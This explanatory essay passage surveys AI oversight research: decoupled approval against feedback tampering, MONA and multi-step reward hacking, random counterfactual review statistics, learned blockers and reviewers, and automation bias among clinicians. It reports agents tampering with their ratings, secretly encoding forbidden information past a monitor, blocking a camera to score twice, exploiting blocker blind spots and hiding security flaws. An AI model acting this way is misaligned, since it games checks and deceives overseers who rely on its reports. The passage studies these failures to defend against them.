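Christiano's later *Concrete approval-directed agents* (2016) turned this into a training procedure. A person reviews a small random share of actions, with help from other AI systems, and a second model can challenge an action before the person scores it. Christiano worried that more capable agents might find unintended ways to get approval. Another system might be able to rebut a deceptive argument, but if the agent threatened the operator or took over the operator's computer, the approval might be registered before anyone could object.

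### Rating an action the agent didn't take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues studied agents that can corrupt their own ratings. In their method, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, the rule that gives each action its probability. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other. Training then uses the rating to change the probability of the rated action.

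Suppose an agent can either do its work, which the overseer rates at 1, or press a button, which the overseer rates at 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating the agent sees. In ordinary training, the agent sees 1 after working and 10 after pressing the button, so it learns to press the button.

When the two actions are separated and the agent presses the button with probability *p*, its average reward is 1 + 10*p* if the overseer rates work and 10*p* if the overseer rates pressing the button. Work earns 1 more whatever the value of *p*, so training favours work.

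The general proof uses the same fact that made a score of −1 for rejection equivalent to leaving the draft out. Call the rated action k, its true rating δ(s, k) in situation s, and the corruption c. The expected update is

average of δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s) + (average of c) × (average of ∇ log π(k | s))

The last average is zero, so the corruption disappears. The two averages in that term can be separated only because the agent drew the rated action independently of the action that caused the corruption.

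Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks stored the feedback, so the agent could change the feedback by pushing a block. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
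|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action (decoupled) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly the rate of accidental tampering. Most of the improvement came from combining approval with short-sighted training, in which the agent learns from the rating of a single action and not from later rewards. This agent tampered when it came across a block on its way to the apples, but it didn't seek one out. Decoupling removed most of what was left. With a different learning algorithm, it cut tampering from 26% to 12%.

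The detector's failure suggests that relying on spotting bad behaviour is risky. The detector had flagged 98% of episodes from an ordinary agent that it hadn't been trained on. But the agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Supervised imitation did well in the same world when its labels arrived securely, tampering in 8% of episodes and earning a return of 14.0. It did much worse when the labels had to pass through the movable blocks. This shows that an imitation learner also needs a secure route for its labels. It isn't good evidence against imitation, because Uesato and colleagues attributed the drop largely to how their blocks stored the labels.

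These results are averages of two training runs, and the overseer was a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards. A human overseer might find decoupled approval harder to give, because it means judging actions whose consequences never happen. The proof also assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every rating in a given situation. An action breaks this assumption if it raises its own rating more than the others.

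This is a serious gap for written recommendations, because a misleading treatment plan affects the doctor who reads it whether or not the hospital carries it out. Decoupling and having a doctor rate each plan before it takes effect both keep what happens after an action from influencing the rating, but the wording of the plan can still influence it.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

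Some bad strategies consist of steps that each look acceptable on their own. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). The high score requires at least two steps together, and no single step is enough to earn it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises

immediate reward + expected later rewards

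and MONA replaces this with

immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, and it must not depend on observing what the action led to. An agent trained this way can still carry out a long plan, as long as the overseer sees the point of each step. It gets no credit for setting up a later reward in a way the overseer doesn't understand.

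Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings:

- **Coding.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made passing them trivial.
- **Loan applications.** A language model reviewed simulated applications in which the applicant's nationality affected how the loan performed. A monitor checked its notes for references to nationality. Under ordinary training, it learned to encode the nationality secretly and use it in the final decision.
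- **Camera Dropbox.** An agent in a small grid world was supposed to score with one block while a camera watched. Under ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and score twice.

MONA prevented the multi-step hack in each setting without anyone having to detect it. In the coding task, the MONA model got a lower training reward than the ordinary one but did much better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. They ran each method ten times.

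*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for the grid world. The ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked the reward and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. Heath took these figures from the original team's released results, so they aren't an independent replication.

That comparison used exact approval, which no human reviewer can give. Farquhar and colleagues found that noisy foresight could still work well, but that hacking could return when approval depended on outcomes. Heath later replaced the exact approval with learned approval, built from one model that predicts intended behaviour and another that predicts hacking. The best of these agents never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original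 work. An agent that can rarely do the task probably also lacks the skill to block the camera and score twice, so the absence of hacking is so far only weak evidence that learned approval prevents it.

Even when MONA works, it rules out some excellent strategies along with the harmful ones. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who approved only moves that made sense in advance would have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they consider the danger from incomprehensible strategies limited.

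A more basic objection to short-sighted training is that it still needs a source of foresight. If the overseer could predict the long-term value of every action perfectly, approval would equal the quantity that ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximise, and the two methods would favour the same actions. In the apple experiments, the approval signal was such an estimate of long-term value. The protection therefore depends on the foresight coming from an overseer's understanding rather than from a record of what scored well. This is hard to maintain in medicine, because a conscientious pharmacist who sees how the model's plans turn out will start approving the kinds of plan that seem to work, and approval will then depend on outcomes again.

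Short-sighted training also removes only the incentive created by the training itself. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model that acquired a "character" elsewhere might still pursue a multi-step hack. In the discussion of Dai's post, Evan Hubinger argued that a model could learn to care about the more distant future because such goals are simpler, even without being rewarded for it. Dai expected gradient descent to remove far-sightedness that hurt current performance. Hubinger doubted this for reinforcement learning, where the agent learns how much to discount rewards within an episode but is not trained in how to discount rewards beyond it.

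MONA also does not address single outputs that win undeserved approval, such as an answer that flatters the user. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the person rating its current action. The one-page treatment plan is a single step, so MONA offers no protection in that case.

### What would a predictor of approval learn?

Approval-directed agents and imitators both depend on predicting what a person would approve of or do, and those predictions may be wrong in unfamiliar cases. According to Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected that such a predictor would form generalisations like "the human approves of actions that maximise expected utility". If its measure of utility differed from the human's, it might predict that the human would approve of an action that killed them.

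Christiano disagreed because he thought a machine could fairly easily learn that people don't generally endorse actions that leave them dead. To a person, predicting that they would endorse such actions would be comically wrong. A rough model of human preferences would at least recommend asking the user and not manipulating them, which would give people the chance to correct the model.

Ryan Carey replied that the answer depends on how the system uses its predictions of approval. If it chooses among things people ordinarily do, a slightly wrong model of approval probably does little harm. If it searches very widely for the action with the highest predicted approval, it is likely to find actions for which the prediction is most wrong. A hospital that takes the first plan the model drafts is safer than one that generates 10,000 plans and picks the one with the highest predicted approval, even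 if both use the same predictor.

### The ceiling on ability

An agent that acts on predicted approval is limited by its overseer as well as by its own ability. Christiano writes that the agent acts only when a decision looks good to both itself and the overseer. In chess, it would play the moves that the overseer thinks are good. He suggested raising this limit by imagining an overseer with more time, assistants and computing power, and by using each generation of agents to help oversee the next. Imitation has a similar limit. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, he considered imitation as a possible answer to manipulation, but noted that researchers had hardly tried it on tasks where machines can outperform people or must work in a very inhuman way.

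The limit comes from the source of the labels, not from supervised training in general. The stock oracle learns from closing prices, so it could become better than every human analyst. The nearest equivalent for a treatment plan is the patient's recovery, but that shows the effect of the treatment the patient received. This is evidence about the doctor's plan if the draft stays sealed, but if the hospital follows the draft, the draft affects its own label.

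Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* considers the broader proposal to restrict AI to supervised and unsupervised learning and give it no direct means of affecting the world. Branwen expects such systems to be less intelligent than agents and worse at acting, so people who use agents would outcompete people who don't. On this view, a supplier that trained only on independent labels, even for sound safety reasons, could lose its customers to one that didn't.

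## How can a few reviewed cases stand for many unreviewed ones?

A supplier can afford to have doctors write their own plans, or carefully rate the model's, for only a small share of cases. Christiano's proposal, counterfactual oversight, is to choose those cases at random.

### The coin toss

Christiano set out the procedure in a post on a reference website, Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. Applied to treatment plans, with the toss after the decision, it goes like this:

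1. The model predicts how a reviewer would rate each plan it could propose, and uses those predictions to choose one.
2. A program tosses a biased coin. Christiano's example is a coin that comes up heads 0.001% of the time.
3. On tails, nobody reviews the plan. On heads, a reviewer receives the plan and the patient's notes, and rates the plan, perhaps days later.
4. The rating becomes a training example, which improves the predictions in step 1.

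The pharmacy acts on the model's plans without waiting for the reviewer. Human review therefore serves only as a check on training, and the check on each action is the model's own prediction of what the reviewer would say. Even when the coin flip selects a dangerous plan for review, the reviewer may reject it too late to protect that patient.

Christiano gives two reasons to consult reviewers even when the predictions are good. A reviewer who judged one case in a century would forget how to do it, and the predictor needs examples. How many it needs depends on what else it has learned. From the request "Please be careful with those boxes", a capable predictor could infer that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them, without an example of a dropped box. A weak predictor might need regular ratings, though many similar systems could share them.

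In the Arbital post, the coin toss comes before the decision. The order doesn't matter as long as the model can't tell how the coin landed, but tossing it afterwards makes this much easier to ensure.

### What random selection guarantees

Once a model is in use, the cases can change, or a coincidence in its training data may not hold elsewhere. For example, doctors at one clinic might always write a weekday beside a weekly drug. A model trained on that clinic's plans could rely on the weekday and make mistakes at a hospital where nobody writes it.

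If the supplier keeps drawing its training cases at random from live use, the second hospital's plans turn up in the sample in proportion to their number. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* makes a stronger claim. When the selection comes after the decision and the model can't predict it, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases used for training and the rest. In symbols,

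P(harm | reviewed) = P(harm | not reviewed)

The same fact helps with training. If each case has a 0.001% chance of review, the expected update is 0.001% of the update that the supplier would get by reviewing everything, and it points in the same direction. The model has no way to behave well only on the reviewed cases, because nothing it receives separates them from the others. (A careless supplier can spoil this, for instance by sending reviewed cases through a system that formats them differently.)

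This equation is about probabilities, so a sample of ten can easily contain no harmful plans even when there are many among the rest of the day's plans. The equation also concerns actual harm, but reviewers record only the harm they recognise. And it holds only for the period in which the supplier drew the sample, so last year's reviews don't cover a drug that came into use this year.

Christiano thinks the full procedure is overkill for most present uses, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to pick their training cases. He was interested in whether supervised learning would break down as systems became very powerful. Finding a solution that was fairly robust in theory and added fairly little overhead suggested to him that changing data and misleading coincidences would not cause such a breakdown.

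### Time to think

Suppose hospitals across a country use the model for a million treatment decisions a day. Reviewing each decision for 30 seconds would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days. At a review rate of 0.001%, reviewers would see about ten decisions a day, and ten pharmacists could each spend a whole day on one.

*AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), a profile for the Future of Life Institute, quotes Christiano as saying that a good evaluation might take several hours for a decision the machine made in one second. The profile compares this to an amateur chess player studying a stronger player's move. A few minutes wouldn't be enough, but in a few hours she could go through the alternatives and see the move's purpose. Christiano suggests that because the verdict can arrive so late, a group or even a whole democracy could give it.

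Slow review should lower the miss rate, and because the model learns to predict the slow verdict, some of the benefit could extend to decisions nobody reviews. Arbital proposes testing this by recording the circumstances of some decisions, having people deliberate over them at length, and comparing how well the model and a person deciding on the spot predict their conclusions. If the model predicts them better, relying on its predictions may be better than having a person check decisions in real time.

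Christiano argues that with a strong predictor, any failure is either a failure of prediction or one that would also have happened under human oversight. A weak predictor will make mistakes that a person on the ward would have caught.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose one in 10,000 of those million daily decisions is harmful, so the model makes 100 harmful decisions a day. Each has a one in 100,000 chance of reaching a reviewer, so the reviewers see a harmful decision about once every 1,000 days. By then, about 100,000 harmful decisions have gone ahead.

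That is only the average wait. There is a 37% chance that no harmful decision reaches the reviewers in the first 1,000 days, and a 5% chance that none does in 3,000 days, which is more than eight years.

Now suppose the reviewers have looked at n random cases and found no harm. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of a clean record like this is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 3/n. For reviewers who see ten cases a day, this gives:

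| Clean cases | Time needed | Harm rate could still be | Harmful decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 month | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,650 | 1 year | 0.08% | about 820 |
| 30,000 | 8 years | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 820 years | 0.0001% | 1 |

The number of decisions the model makes doesn't appear in the formula. Three hundred clean cases support the same 1% bound whether a system makes a million decisions a day or a billion. This makes sampling attractive for large systems, although the number of people harmed at a given rate still grows with the number of decisions.

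The table assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful decision. If they approve a share m of the harmful ones, the bound rises to 3/(n(1 − m)). If they approve 20%, the bound is a quarter higher. If they approve 97% because the harm is subtle, the bound is about 100/n, so a year of reviews could find no harm even if the harm rate were 2.7%, or some 27,000 decisions a day. The reviewed cases must also come from the same model as the unreviewed ones. A supplier that retrains every month has only about 300 cases for the current version, unless it assumes that the new version is no worse than the old one.

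### Choosing cases on purpose

The model might stop making a harmful decision even if no one has reviewed an example of it, because it generalises from other corrections. In *An open theoretical question relevant to AI control*, Christiano asked how much a developer could count on this. In his scenario, a predictor answers 100,000 questions a day in place of a person, who has time to answer only one of them. A day is bad if any answer is unacceptable, and Christiano asked how many bad days there might be before the predictor is good enough.

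He measures errors by log loss, which is higher the less probability the predictor gave to the person's actual answer. He assumes that over any sequence of training questions, the predictor's total loss is at most 10 bits more than that of some good-enough predictor. He also assumes that on a bad day, the expected excess is at least one bit across all 100,000 of that day's questions. A question picked at random that day may therefore have an average excess of only 1/100,000 of a bit. At that rate, the training questions could take 10 × 100,000 = 1,000,000 bad days, or over 2,700 years, to reach the 10-bit limit.

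This is a worst case, in which the errors occur as if an adversary had chosen them. Christiano doubted that any strategy could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days, but 1,000 would be a huge improvement. One method achieves this if the predictor keeps an explicit list of hypotheses and at least one in a thousand, by weight, is good enough. Each day, the person answers the question on which the hypotheses disagree most. Christiano didn't know how to apply this method to a predictor whose hypotheses are hidden, as in a neural network.

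*A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* also has the system ask a person when its predictors disagree. They might disagree when the system can't stop to wait for an answer. As a partial remedy, the system predicts which questions are coming and asks in advance about one the predictors disagree on.

Ordinary knowledge of medicine might work as well for the hospitals. Suppose all 100 harmful decisions a day are among 1,000 plans for drugs that patients take weekly. If the pharmacists draw their ten cases from those 1,000 plans, they see about one harmful plan a day instead of one every 1,000 days. But this works only because somebody already suspected where the harm was. Finding no harmful plans in a sample of weekly drugs also gives no evidence about the other 999,000 decisions, so the supplier would still need to choose some cases with the coin.

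In *Active learning for opaque predictors*, Christiano distinguished two ways wrong predictions could cause serious trouble. The system might keep making bad predictions in situations that reviewers almost never see, or a few bad predictions might be catastrophic by themselves. He considered the uncorrected errors the more fundamental problem and hoped that better selection of cases for review would fix them. Better selection might later help with catastrophes too, if the same methods could generate dangerous test cases before any arose in practice.

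### Low stakes and high stakes

Random review can control average harm, but it can't prevent a particular irreversible harm, because reviewers usually don't see that case and, when they do, they may judge it only after the harm has occurred.

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* describes when good average behaviour is enough. Stakes are low if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Errors in appointment letters would be low-stakes, as would many errors in medicine. Mistakenly recommending methotrexate daily instead of weekly would not, because it can kill the patient.

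The formal version takes a series of T decisions. Let U[t](y) be the expected value of giving output y at decision t, if the system behaves as intended at every later decision. Let ρ be the largest difference that one output can make to this value, and let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the system has learned from what it did. The goal is for the total value to fall short of a well-behaved system's by no more than a constant times

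ρ × k × √T

The average shortfall over T decisions is proportional to ρk/√T, so it halves each time the number of decisions quadruples. When cases change, the system may do badly until retraining catches up, but the loss from that period is small compared with everything that follows. If ρk is as large as everything at stake, the bound is useless, because the worst could happen before the system learned anything.

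To argue for the bound, Christiano replaces a well-behaved system's decisions with the real ones, one at a time. The total shortfall is then the sum of the losses from single decisions, and online training reduces this sum. The √T rate is a theorem for simple (convex) problems. For neural networks, Christiano argues only that something similar is reasonable to expect, and he assumes training with a perfect measure of value, which no reviewer can supply. Sparse review also lengthens the delay. In the hospital example, about a billion decisions pass, on average, before a reviewer sees a harmful one.

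The assumption also requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or take control from people. Even then, Christiano thinks the situation could be very risky. If people couldn't understand what the systems were doing, things could get worse in thousands of small steps, none of which would be a disaster by itself.

Where stakes are high, a developer needs additional safeguards. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing the AI alignment problem into making oversight good enough and avoiding catastrophes. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we aren't willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian.

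There, he proposed finding the catastrophes before the system meets them. Reviewers judge made-up situations as well as real ones, so training can begin before the system does anything in the world. Ideally, the developer would search every possible situation, add each catastrophic response to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until none remained. No computer could search them all, so Christiano suggested a second model that tries to construct situations where the first fails. He thought this had serious problems and wouldn't work alone. A commenter also pointed out that the approach assumes some policy is never catastrophic, whatever happens in the world. In a sufficiently hostile world, any policy could lead to disaster, so reviewers would have to judge whether the system's actions were reasonable, not just their outcomes.

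The system can also ask for help before it acts. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can consult a mentor at any step and otherwise gets no feedback. The paper multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because later successes can't make up for a catastrophe. If each decision carries a one in a million risk, the average risk is tiny, but the chance of getting through a million decisions without a catastrophe is only about 37%.

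They proved that, in general, a learner that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. Rare questions suffice under two further conditions. The mentor's way of deciding must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary settings without catastrophes. And what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one:

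loss of safety from copying the mentor's action in x′ when facing x ≤ L × distance between x and x′

where L is a fixed number. Under these conditions, both the share of steps with a question and the total extra risk, compared with the mentor's own, go to zero as the number of steps grows. The condition on similarity is demanding in medicine. Two patients may have the same notes except for one kidney result that makes methotrexate dangerous for one of them, and the measure of distance would have to put those two patients far apart.

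### Teaching a program to refuse

In an earlier experiment, every action was still checked, but a program took over the checking from a person. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted a reinforcement learning program to learn without making a single catastrophic mistake. Such a program normally learns that an action is terrible by trying it.

In their scheme, a person checked each of the learner's actions before it took effect. If the action was catastrophic, the person substituted a safe one and the learner received a penalty. The software recorded every situation and proposed action, along with whether the person had blocked it. The researchers then paused the game and trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's refusals. They set its threshold for blocking low because a needless refusal does little harm, while a missed catastrophe counts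 as failure. From then on, the Blocker checked every action in place of the person.

They tried this on three Atari games. Two of the researchers did the overseeing, which took about four and a half hours per game. Atari games have no real catastrophes, so they chose certain events to count as catastrophic. A person could prevent any of these events at the last moment without being good at the game. Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

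| Game | Catastrophe | Result with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The player dies on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

For comparison, the researchers penalized some learners for catastrophic actions without blocking those actions. These learners caused far fewer catastrophes than learners with no oversight, but the rate never seemed to reach zero. In Pong, the cause was forgetting. Once the learner avoided the bottom of the screen, it got no new examples of what happened there, and further training made it forget what it had learned. The probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers switched off both learning and random choice, the learner stopped attempting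 catastrophic actions. Penalizing bad actions therefore didn't remove the need to check later ones, and in the main experiment the Blocker stayed on permanently.

Road Runner gave the worst results because its catastrophes were more varied and could increase the learner's score. Dying at the right moment sent the player back to repeat part of the first level, where it could score more than on the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner began to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate then rose almost to the level without oversight. The Blocker presumably failed because that position looked unlike its training examples.

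The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the person's labels for the 20,000 frames. The retrained Blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. This suggests that a learned reviewer can turn a few human mistakes into a weakness that the learner exploits thousands of times.

### The cost of a safe learner

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

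In Pong, human review took 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or a little over four hours. It was this quick because the untrained learner often attempted catastrophes, which the person then refused. Once the learner had improved, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

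The hospital calculation has the same difficulty. As a model improves, harmful examples become rarer, so a reviewer has to read more harmless cases to find each one. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the player explores many rooms and can fall off ledges, the researchers estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year. They concluded that their version of the scheme wouldn't scale even to other Atari games, let alone to richer environments.

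Handing over to the Blocker still saved a lot of work where it succeeded. In a short 2018 account of the project, Saunders and colleagues report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took four hours. At that rate, a person would have needed 500 hours to oversee all 5 million frames of training (the paper gives 125). The 2017 paper suggested several ways to reduce the labour further, such as using learners that look for catastrophes early, or calling the person back only when the learner nears something unfamiliar. The second idea needs a program that always recognises a new danger, which is close to the problem it is meant to solve.

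### Learned reviewers in 2026

Software companies now use models as reviewers in ordinary products. Coding agents, which write and run programs for a user, used to stop often to ask for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that an automatic check reviews the agent's actions instead, by default, on several of the company's plans. Anthropic reports that users had been approving 97% of requests, and that the automatic check matched or beat manual review on every measure the company tested.

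OpenAI reports that with a similar feature, its coding agent Codex stops to wait for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval. Most actions run without approval inside a sandbox, an area of the computer with restricted access. When an action would go outside those limits, a separate agent reviews the request and gives a reason for its decision. If the request is refused, the first agent must find a safer method or ask the user. OpenAI describes this in its documentation as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits stay the same.

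OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of the requests that reach it, but this figure can't show how good the reviewer is. If 1% of requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all requests, and so would one that refused 1% at random. Both companies were also reporting on their own products.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, offer a guarantee in place of a company's assurance, and their reviewers are weaker than the agent under review. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a score U. One of them is a cautious default. Each reviewer also scores every action, and the penalty Δ adds up how far the reviewers' scores for an action differ from their scores for the default. The system takes the action with the highest

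U − λΔ

where λ sets how cautious it is. After each action, λ changes by η × (loss − α), where α is the rate of harm that the owner will tolerate, η is a step size, and the loss is 1 for a harmful action and 0 otherwise. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. The two balance when one action in 20 is harmful.

If the default action is harmless and the reviewers score every other action at least slightly differently from it, the long-run rate of harm can't exceed α, however the cases arrive. Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software problems. A coding agent wrote three solutions to each, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a smaller model reviewed the solutions, each seeing only four other files chosen at random.

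With a target of 5%, the system chose a flawed solution for 5.0% of the problems, compared with 55.0% when it ignored the reviewers. It solved 14.3% of the problems, down from 29.0% without oversight and slightly more than the 12.0% it solved when it always took the default.

The method requires a report after each action on whether it caused harm. The researchers could supply these reports because they had arranged for the flaws themselves. Delayed reports slow the method without removing its guarantee, but the hospitals review only ten decisions a day, so nearly all their decisions would never get a report. Overman and Bayati also say that controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and that their method should be used alongside monitoring of individual actions.

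## Do people reject bad recommendations when they see them?

People reject some bad recommendations, but in some experiments they were less accurate with a wrong recommendation than with none. Under this safeguard, a reviewer must recognise harm in a draft they have just read, and automation bias makes that harder. Researchers first described the bias in aviation and later found it among doctors who used decision-support software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

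### Doctors given wrong advice

The review's clearest estimate comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
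|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The early suggestions were all correct, which probably made this worse. The researchers also chose the mistakes themselves instead of using a real AI, and an actual product's mistakes might be easier or harder to spot.

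In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues had 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

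Doctors who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the answers. Physicians given only error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group. Both groups got sound recommendations on three of the six cases, so the flawed recommendations probably lowered performance on the other three by about twice as much as these averages suggest. If both groups did equally well on the sound cases, the second group still put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with flawed recommendations.

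No group in this trial worked without AI, so the gap reflects both the harm of wrong advice and the help of right advice. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected in a reply that wrong information from any source would have the same effect.

An earlier experiment supports them. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave physicians chest X-rays along with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the diagnoses worse under either label. A doctor may therefore accept "once a day" because it is on the page, not because a machine wrote it. This changes the explanation more than the hospital's risk, since the patient takes the same dose either way.

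### Forming a view first

If seeing the recommendation causes the trouble, the reviewer could decide on an answer before looking at it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* offers some support for this. It reports that clinicians were noticeably more likely to defer to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested the remedy on 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each person classified 40 recordings of heartbeats as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI that had supposedly been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers made the advice get worse during the test. It was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then for 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half of the participants saw the advice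 before they heard each recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

The participants' final answers fell from 81% correct in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who saw the advice first got 65% correct, while those who answered before seeing it got 52%. Yet their initial answers did not get significantly worse over the experiment, so they lost the accuracy when they revised those answers. In the last block, the researchers also paired each recording with a picture of a different heartbeat, as a further sign that something was wrong. Participants saw the same picture when they gave their initial answers, so the picture alone doesn't explain the loss.

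Only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. A moderate decline is hard to notice. A listener who is right 80% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, would on average disagree with a 90% accurate AI on 2.6 recordings in ten and with a 60% accurate one on 4.4. Any of those roughly two extra disagreements could be the listener's own mistake.

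This doesn't explain the last block, where the same listener would disagree on eight in ten recordings. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their initial answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) likewise report in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

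The heart-sound study was small, and its participants had no patient to examine, so forming a view first may still help elsewhere. The initial answers are also useful in the training check. In the last three blocks, they were more accurate than the final answers, so a supplier would have trained on better data by keeping the initial answers as labels. Those labels would also be independent of the model's output, as Dai's scheme for oracles requires.

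### Explanations and warnings

Software can also show reviewers information, such as an explanation, to help them judge a recommendation. Explanations helped only slightly in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues on AI models that read medical images. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. With a standard model, predictions and explanations together raised accuracy by over four points.

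Warnings worked better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a second trial by Qazi and colleagues. 72 physicians trained in AI each diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, and a numerical rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

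The researchers calculated the traffic light from the ratings of three other language models, so it did more than remind physicians to be careful. Some of the gain may therefore have come from physicians following the light rather than reading more closely. If so, the remedy would fail whenever all three models missed the same mistake.

### People who overruled the machine

Some reviewers have done better in their ordinary work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a computer's risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. A technical fault made the software show the wrong score for some families. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it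 required a supervisor's approval.

These workers had information besides the score, including what the caller had told them. A doctor who has just examined the patient also has additional information, which a contractor who sees only the draft months later lacks.

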